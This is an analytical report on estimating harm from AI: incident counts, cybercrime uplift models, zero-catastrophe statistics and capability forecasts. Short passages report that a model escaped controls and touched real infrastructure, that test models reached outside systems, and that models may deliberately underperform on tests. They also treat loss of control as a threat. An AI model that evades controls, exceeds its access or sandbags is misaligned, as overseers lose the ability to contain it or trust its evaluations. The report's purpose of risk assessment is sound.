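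Driverless cars are one of the few cases with decent data on both harm and use, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from figures that Waymo, the largest operator, has announced, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the trend.

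Their estimates for chatbots and self-harm are much rougher. Using figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, and assuming that other chatbots are similar, they estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The share of bad responses is useful for judging whether chatbots are getting safer, and it fell from 60% to about a third. But a ranking by expected harm has to be based on the total, which grew by two-thirds.

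Measuring each theme's share of news coverage doesn't remove the problem. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's records into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares are growing while others are shrinking. Because the shares add up to 100%, a surge in stories about deepfakes can lower the share of privacy incidents even if the number of privacy incidents rises.

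### How far reported and actual cybercrime differ

The FBI received 859,532 complaints of cybercrime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. The worldwide estimate of about $500 billion a year (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) is about 30 times as large.

According to Anterola and colleagues, the estimate comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and then combined three independent sources. Two were surveys, one of British businesses and one of individual Americans, that asked whether they had been victims. The researchers scaled both up to the whole world. The third was global spending on cybersecurity, used as a proxy for the cost of defence. Surveys include victims who never complain to the police, but scaling them up requires assumptions about countries where nobody was surveyed, which is presumably one reason the interval is so wide.

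The factor of 30 exaggerates under-reporting, because one figure covers the world and the other mostly covers Americans. If a quarter of the global harm falls on the United States, roughly its share of the world economy, the American total would be $125 billion, or 7.5 times the reported losses. At the two ends of the interval, the multiple would be 1.5 or 15. The figures still aren't fully comparable, because the global estimate includes spending on defence, which people don't report to the FBI.

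Surveys of fraud victims also point to heavy under-reporting. Mengesha and colleagues cite American research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud, or one in 21, complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017. People who lose a lot are presumably more likely to complain, so multiplying the reported losses by 21 would probably overstate the total.

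The share of the harm due to AI is even harder to estimate. Complaints that mention AI accounted for 4.3% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Applying that percentage to $500 billion would give about $21 billion a year, but the percentage depends on what victims noticed. Complaints that mention AI account for 7% of investment fraud losses, while 84% of those losses come from "pig butchering", a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The true share involving AI could be almost anywhere between those figures.

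Even a perfect count of crimes involving AI would not measure uplift, because an analyst would also need to know what the same criminals would have stolen without AI, which no complaint form records. Mengesha and colleagues assume that practically all sophisticated attacks on financial firms now involve AI in some way. But they also report an assessment by the telecoms company Verizon that AI's main effect so far has been to automate and scale up familiar techniques. Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion as their baseline for a world without AI, although some of the criminals behind it were presumably already using AI.

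### What an absence of catastrophes proves

No AI incident is known to have killed a million people. The four years without such an incident since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are very weak evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose that catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

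e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

With four years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 0.75 catastrophes per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. So the record rules out only yearly probabilities above roughly one half.

| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the rate per year | Upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
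| 4 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 1% |

The bound is the highest rate that the record fails to exclude, so it is not a best guess. The four clean years are evidence against very high rates. If the hazard rate were 30% a year, the chance of four clean years would be only 24%, compared with 92% if it were 2%. Someone who initially thought those two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at about 79%. But most of the decisions that governments face depend on differences like the one between 2% and 0.1%. Four clean years can barely distinguish those rates, because the chance of a clean record would be 92% at the higher rate and 99.6% at the lower one.

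The decades of AI research before ChatGPT cannot tighten the bound for current systems, even though seventy years without a catastrophe would put the rate below about 0.04 per year. A chess program from 1990 could not have caused a catastrophe however long it ran, so its record is irrelevant to systems that can write malicious code or carry out a long series of actions on their own.

The same problem affects the last four years, since the models of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026. When the rate changes from year to year, a record with no catastrophes limits only the sum of the yearly rates, which must be below about 3. A rate that doubled every year could have been 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 over the four years without exceeding that limit. The rate for the fifth year would then be 3.2, which means a 96% chance of catastrophe. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that if the danger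 is growing quickly, the clean record puts almost no limit on next year's risk.

Near misses are more informative because there are some to count. The World Internet Conference cites disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. A model at OpenAI got around controls and affected real infrastructure, while badly configured tests at Anthropic let models reach outside systems. These cases show that some steps towards loss of control can happen. But the records don't include how many similar events went unreported or what fraction of such events would end in disaster, and an analyst would need both numbers to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

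### Which threats the records can rank

Incident data can support a ranking when the lowest plausible figure for one threat is higher than the highest plausible figure for another. Fraud data come closest to meeting this condition. Investment scams made up 71% of the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. They would still exceed the other crimes combined unless those crimes were far more under-reported. However, the figures measure losses from crimes that involved AI, not how much AI added to those losses.

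Deepfakes also appear often in incident records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, and that the share of incidents involving fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This is enough evidence to rank deepfakes near the top of the harms already under way, but not to measure their scale. Non-consensual sexual deepfakes are now so common that Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveying the population instead of counting individual cases.

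For cybercrime more broadly, the records show that the total harm is very large, but not how much AI adds. They don't reliably show trends for specific targets either. In Verizon's data, confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between two consecutive years, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The mix of organisations that supply Verizon with data changes from year to year, so Mengesha and colleagues call the trend "unclassifiable". They say the same of deepfake investment scams, because nobody knows how many people the scammers approached without success. The records can therefore be used to rank these threats roughly by present harm, but not by how quickly each is becoming more dangerous.

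Wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition are harder to rank, even though they have already happened. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two in 2024, but there is no full count of facial recognition searches by state and local police, and many cases may never have reached a court or a newspaper. Gradual harms to employment or democracy are even harder to rank, because they may never produce an event to enter in a database.

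Loss of control and AI-assisted biological attacks have no record of catastrophic harm. A ranking of threats by past deaths or losses would therefore put both last until the first catastrophe happened.

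## Estimating harm from its causal steps

Analysts can estimate a threat without a record of past disasters. Nuclear engineers had hardly any meltdowns to count, but they could find out how often pumps, valves and operators failed. From those rates they could calculate the chance of a sequence of failures that would damage a reactor's core. This technique is called *probabilistic risk assessment*, and Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it for AI. An analyst splits the path to a disaster into steps, looks for evidence on each step and combines the results.

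### How the steps combine

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has three steps and fails unless all three succeed. The first has a 50% chance of success. The second has a 40% chance if the first succeeds, and the third has a 10% chance if the first two do. The whole attack then succeeds 2% of the time:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02

Expected harm per year follows from three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

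Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, and each success does $1 million of harm. With AI, they make 2,000 attempts, and the chance of success at the third step rises from 10% to 15%, so the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time.

Without AI: 1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million

With AI: 2,000 × 0.03 × $1 million = $60 million

The uplift is the difference, $40 million. The extra attempts alone would have raised expected harm to $40 million, and the better success rate alone to $30 million. Because the two effects multiply, together they triple expected harm, from $20 million to $60 million.

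The third step is the bottleneck. Making it certain would raise the original 2% chance to 20%, while making the first step certain would raise it only to 4%. An AI system that is excellent at the easy steps may therefore add little harm until it can help with the hard one.

Attackers sometimes have more than one way past an obstacle. If two independent routes have chances p₁ and p₂ of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Two routes with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of 19%, so an analyst who knew of only one would underestimate the harm by almost half.

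### SaferAI's six steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues build a six-step method on this arithmetic. They work with SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

They first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they keep a small set that are realistic, mostly known from past cases and likely to change with AI.

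The second step is to break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every stage and the damage per successful attack. The first two are estimated separately because AI could draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster. Splitting a scenario into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to match with evidence, but experts may imagine different versions of the attack for different pieces, and the combined estimate may then not describe any attack that could really happen.

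Murray and colleagues then take the baseline from crime statistics, past cases and expert review. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, they gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three, which suggests that the review could catch errors, though they tested only one person.

The fourth step is to pick *key risk indicators*, measurable proxies for part of the risk. Direct evidence of how AI changes criminals' success rates is scarce, so Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. A suitable benchmark is relevant to the scenario, respected by researchers and hard enough that the best systems still score well below 100%.

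Experts then connect the indicators to uplift. For one benchmark task, they estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed at this stage using an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts fill in the values between. The results relate harm to AI ability, even for abilities that no system has yet, but they don't show when a system will have them, which requires a separate forecast.

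The last step combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. For each quantity, every expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A computer draws a value for each quantity from these ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Each run uses a single expert's answers, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals, which averaging the experts' answers first would hide.

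### Nine models of cybercrime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured all harm in dollars. They chose two of about two dozen benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 flaws in real software.

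One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Its baseline is a simple product:

10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The researchers compared this with an outside figure. If everyone they believe does this work earned as much in ransoms as the members of these ten groups, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The two figures are fairly close, which is reassuring, but the comparison tests only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the $0.8 million. The rest is the cost of recovering from the attack.

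Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part in a Delphi study of how AI would change this scenario. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken far too long, so the researchers also prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five experts with different backgrounds. These simulated experts covered every scenario, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

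The human experts and AI estimators can be compared on the ransomware scenario, where they largely agreed about probabilities. The AI estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the AI estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the gaps compound. If the AI estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each half the human ones, the AI estimate of total harm would be an eighth of the human one. In some comparisons, the human experts estimated an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the AI estimators did.

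Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The AI estimators sometimes predicted less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones. The human estimators also made mistakes. One estimated AI-assisted crime at a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

According to these estimates, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. A system that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase harm further. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more.

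Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the increase in harm. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its growth. In the invented example, doubling the attempts would account for 63% of the increase, and raising the success rate by half would account for 37%. No factor consistently contributed the most across the nine scenarios, though attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

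The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large firms, where expected harm was lower with AI than without it. The AI estimators reasoned that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also point to a statistical cause, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the baseline is between 500 and 5,000 attempts, with 1,000 the most likely. The formula they use for such ranges puts the average at

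(500 + 4 × 1,000 + 5,000) ÷ 6 = 1,583

If an estimator then predicts 1,200 attempts with AI, with a range of 900 to 1,500, the average is also 1,200. The best guess has risen by 20%, but the average has fallen by 24% only because the range is narrower. The apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios may be partly an artefact of narrower ranges.

Uncertainty within a single scenario is enormous. For ransomware against small firms, the AI estimators' answers gave these totals for expected harm per year:

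| AI ability | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| All benchmark tasks solved | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $102 million baseline is a product of best guesses, so it isn't directly comparable with these simulated values. In the top row, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think they could help with relative comparisons, such as setting priorities. Such comparisons are reasonable within one scenario, because a mistake in the number of criminal groups, for example, affects both rows and largely cancels out. They are much less reasonable between cybercrime and another threat, because the errors have different sources and won't cancel.

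### A provisional total for cybercrime

Anyone deciding whether to release an AI model would want a total for all cybercrime, which nine narrow scenarios don't provide. Anterola and colleagues attempted one in July 2026. They divided their baseline of $500 billion a year among ten types of crime, then assumed how many extra attempts AI would cause and how many of those would succeed. For ransomware against large companies, the baseline has 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million of harm per success. AI adds 10% more attempts, 60% of which succeed:

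5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Over the ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, if the public had access to it. The total changes with the baseline and with who can use the model:

| Access to the model | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
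| Public online access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public online access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The researchers state that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the numbers for the ten crimes so that the total would be $500 billion, and they have no source for how much each restriction on access reduces harm. They did not run a Monte Carlo simulation, so the table gives ranges only for the baseline.

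The 60% success rate is based on a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts. But when Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the separate stages of such an attack, they got 8.4%, which is far below even the 50% they assume for such attacks without AI. They do not reconcile these figures.

The choice between 60% and 8.4% affects only part of the total. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other high-volume crimes, for which the success rates are assumptions, so a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year by this calculation.

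The calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from high-volume crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. The calculation also leaves out some harm, because it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts and not to those that criminals would have made anyway. In the invented example, this method would give an uplift of $30 million instead of $40 million. If existing attempts at the six less sophisticated types of crime also succeeded at the higher rates, they would add another $96.5 billion, which is more than the published figure.

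Anterola and colleagues make firm claims only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year even with the lowest baseline. The calculation supports the claim of more than $1 billion much better than it supports the $67.9 billion figure.

### Why there is no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues began the same exercise for biological weapons but stopped before producing a numerical estimate. Cybercrime analysts can observe attempts, successes and losses, at least roughly. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts have to estimate all three, with no later outcomes against which to correct their mistakes.

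Evidence on AI's contribution is also uneven. AI systems do so well on some tests of written knowledge that the tests no longer distinguish between them. The current bottlenecks are physical work and practical skill, which existing tests cover poorly. Large gains in knowledge may therefore add little to the chance of a successful attack, just as improving the easy steps did in the invented example.

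Anthropic's trials, which measure how much its models help people with the work, come closest to covering the whole process. Scores were 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. This apparent decline could be noise, because the trials were small and came without confidence intervals. A model that recognises a test may also underperform. Anterola and colleagues expect specialised design tools and laboratory automation to ease the bottlenecks, and attackers with alternative routes may already face lower barriers than a single chain of steps implies.

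The formula can still estimate the relative change in harm. If AI made one necessary step 50% more likely to succeed and changed nothing else, expected harm would rise by 50%, whatever the other numbers were. But nobody can rank a 50% increase in an unknown amount against a dollar figure for fraud. To get further, Anterola and colleagues want experts to estimate the uplift at the hardest steps and state their uncertainty explicitly. They also want a test of the whole process that outsiders can repeat.

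### Rough bands and causal networks

Loss of control poses a different problem with the baseline because it could not happen without AI, so all the harm counts as uplift. Murray and colleagues believe their method can handle loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cybercrime.

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that engineers' techniques carry over to AI unchanged. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators and transformers with known failure rates, but modern AI systems have no such parts. These systems may also fail in ways their designers never considered, and their behaviour can change with each update. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. Assessors put likelihood and severity into broad bands and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Murray and colleagues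 warn that the number of scenarios could become overwhelming.

As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the suggested formula for likelihood has three parts:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

For loss of control, "misuse" would mean that the system itself acts against its developers' wishes. If an assessor puts the first probability between 10% and 100%, and each of the other two between 1% and 10%, the product lies between 0.001% and 1%, a thousandfold range. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the middle 90% of results span a factor of about 46, assuming that all values within each range are equally plausible on a logarithmic scale. But one assessor's errors are probably linked, since someone who underestimates how often AI systems will misbehave may also underestimate the damage.

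Even the thousandfold range allows some comparisons. A threat with a 5% chance of equally severe harm clearly ranks above this one, but one with a 0.1% chance could rank above or below it.

Success at one step can also be correlated with success at the others. For example, half of all attackers might be skilled and succeed at each of three steps 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. Each step then succeeds 50% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But skilled attackers complete all three steps 51.2% of the time and unskilled ones 0.8%, so the overall rate is 26%. Multiplying the averages misses about half of the successful attacks because most attackers who get past the first step are skilled.

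A *Bayesian network* can represent this. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and the probability of each item depends on the items that point to it. The analyst would draw arrows from "skill" to each of the three steps. Learning that an attacker had passed the first step would then raise both the estimated probability that the attacker was skilled and the estimated chance of success at later steps.

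Murray and colleagues use a simple Bayesian network. They ask experts for the chance of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. In the example, the right answers would be 50%, 68% and about 76%, which multiply to 26%. These conditional chances are harder to judge than a plain average. The researchers also leave out some links, such as the likelihood that a higher success rate would attract more attackers.

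An error in testing AI systems could affect every scenario at once. If testers fail to bring out a system's full ability, or the system deliberately performs below it, all the estimates of harm will be too low.

### What the calculations leave out

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have not included every route to a successful attack. For simplicity, they give the missing routes a probability of zero. If the listed routes had a 3% chance of success and the missing ones an independent 2%, the true chance would be 4.9%.

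Missing routes matter most where AI makes a new kind of attack possible, because there is no baseline and there are no past cases. Murray and colleagues admit that they chose mostly familiar crimes as scenarios. They defend this choice for a 12-month horizon, over which new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the danger. That defence would be much weaker over ten years. Other simplifications could make the cyber estimates too high, since the researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't adapt.

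Benchmarks are a weak basis for estimating real crime. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures how well a system deceives people, although phishing had the largest uplift. The researchers linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench scores, though they doubted that the two are closely related. No data connect a given score to criminals' success, so the experts relied on judgement to make the connection. Controlled trials of people working with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive and can't cover systems that don't exist yet.

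Benchmarks also become less informative as systems improve. The best score on Cybench rose from 55% in October 2025 to about 93% by July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, who rejected the benchmark as an indicator for that reason. Once systems can solve every task in a benchmark, estimates that rely on it can't distinguish a dangerous system from a far more dangerous one.

The simulation does not produce a risk curve either, because its results show how unsure the experts are about average harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. Suppose all the experts agree on a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. Expected harm would be $100 million a year, and the simulation would show no uncertainty, even though the loss in any year would be either nothing or $100 billion. This limitation hardly matters for fraud, where many small losses add up to a fairly steady total, but for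 loss of control it would hide the extreme outcomes that worry people most. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such outcomes separately.

Some harms have no clear sequence of steps. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, where effects build on each other over time. If wages in an occupation fall over ten years, there is no attacker, attempt or success to count. Automating AI research could make several other threats worse, but Anterola and colleagues considered modelling its harms infeasible and based their proposed threshold on the speed of AI progress instead. A ranking built only from step-by-step models would leave out such threats, much as incident records do.

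### Checking the estimates against later losses

Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers are worth having, even when many of the inputs are guesses, because they can be shown to be wrong. Someone who predicts a "significant" increase in harm can claim to have been right after almost any outcome. But if a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and recorded losses barely change, that is strong evidence against the model, and its makers know to review their estimates.

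This reply is most convincing for frequent crimes and large effects. In surveys by the security company Sophos, which the cyber study draws on, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one. A doubling caused by AI could go unnoticed among swings that large, though a tenfold increase probably would not. AI systems also improve while losses accumulate, so it is hard to attribute a change in losses to any particular level of ability.

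Murray and colleagues therefore suggest narrower tests, such as publishing predictions before a controlled trial begins. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. They expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice.

Explicit numbers are useful even before any outcome is known. Someone who disputes the $102 million baseline for ransomware can identify which input they think is wrong (the ten groups, the 200 attacks, the 6.4% or the $0.8 million) and recalculate. For biological attacks and loss of control, this may be the main benefit of explicit numbers for a long time, because years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the size of a small yearly risk.

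## Estimating when a threat will arrive

Step-by-step models of cybercrime relate harm to what AI systems can do, but contain no dates. To estimate when a threat will arrive, an analyst has to decide what level of ability makes it serious, forecast when AI systems will reach that level, and add the time before somebody uses the ability and defences fail.

### From capability to harm

In symbols, the chain is short:

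harm at date t = g(C(t))

C(t) is the capability of AI systems at date t, such as the length of the hacking tasks they can complete. The function g converts capability into the yearly harm it permits, and a causal model is one way to estimate g. C* is the lowest capability that permits harm of a given size, and the onset for that harm is the day C(t) reaches C*.

Suppose C* is 16 times today's level, which is four doublings away. If capability doubles every seven months, the wait is 28 months. If it doubles every four months, the wait is 16. In general:

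months until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(C* ÷ C today)

The time until the threat arrives depends on the logarithm of the growth required, so a mistake about the threshold changes the date less than one might expect. If the threat really needs 64-fold growth, the analyst was wrong by a factor of four, but the date moves by only two doublings, or eight months at the faster pace. A mistake about the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole forecast in proportion.

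So far the formula assumes that harm follows at once. In practice, attackers first have to get hold of a system, learn to use it and find a target whose defences are too weak. With a delay of L months, harm at date t becomes g(C(t − L)). If L is anywhere from 6 to 54 months, the harm begins between 22 and 82 months from now, a range of 60 months. Knowing the doubling time exactly would narrow that range to 48 months, and knowing the delay exactly would narrow it to 12. If all values within each range are equally likely, the delay accounts for 94% of the variance.

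The delay between a model's release and its use in an attack won't always make up most of the time until a threat arrives. A gang that already sends phishing emails can switch to a better model on the day it comes out, but a group planning a biological attack would still need a laboratory, materials and practice.

### METR's time horizons

The seven-month and four-month figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. Each AI system attempts each task six times. The researchers then fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, which in a simple form is

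chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ H)^b)

where b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the system has an even chance. A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a system works for two hours. It means an even chance on a task that would take a skilled newcomer to the project two hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend after expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts:

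| Models included | Doubling time | Time for 16-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 26 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 17 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 12 months |

Two analysts using METR's figures could therefore date the same threat 14 months apart. Later starting points capture recent changes better but rely on fewer models. The choice of tasks also matters, since the new set alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

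Outside analysts have tested how far these numbers depend on METR's methods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace.

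In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty for AI, and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who needs 16-fold growth should check what task length it starts from.

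The best systems are also now too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its 2026 task set, and it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart. At the faster pace, that is almost 15 months of progress, so uncertainty about current capabilities can be nearly as large as the entire 16-month forecast.

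In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some abilities but that models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. An attack whose hardest step requires judgement might therefore arrive later than the coding trend implies.

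AI's performance on real work also lags behind the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The paper also finds that the gap is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would add 20 months to an arrival estimate at the faster pace. Crime is probably at least as messy as office work, so the correction could be large for threats that involve long operations against real organisations.

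### Broader and narrower measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The highest score rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026, or about 15 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. At 15 points a year, the highest score would have been about 169 by then and would have reached 174 roughly four months later.

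The ECI is useful for tracking the overall pace, but it is a poor guide to C*. Nobody has worked out how many points make a system dangerous, and two systems with equal scores may differ in how well they hack. A high score doesn't guarantee competence at ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

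The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests abilities that are closer to particular threats. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. However, as the technology journalist Quinn pointed out, the tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The tests therefore provide evidence about C(t), but much less about g, which depends on the defences an attacker would meet.

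In biology, AISI found that AI systems had already overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This finding is harder to turn into a date than the cyber trend. The bottlenecks are mostly practical, so extrapolating the scores further does little to help estimate when an attack becomes feasible.

### Trends that bend

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Someone who had expected a model to reach Mythos Preview's level in 16 months would have had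 about nine months to prepare.

The benchmarks mostly measure *exploitation*, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A single release can therefore bring one step of an attack months ahead of schedule without much changing another.

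A much sharper bend was reported in November 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for all 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

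This doesn't mean that threats are arriving seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that gap equals almost a year and a half of progress. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, that loss does not measure this stage. In December, METR hypothesized that differences in how well models use longer outputs could explain why loss had broken its trend when the ECI had not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

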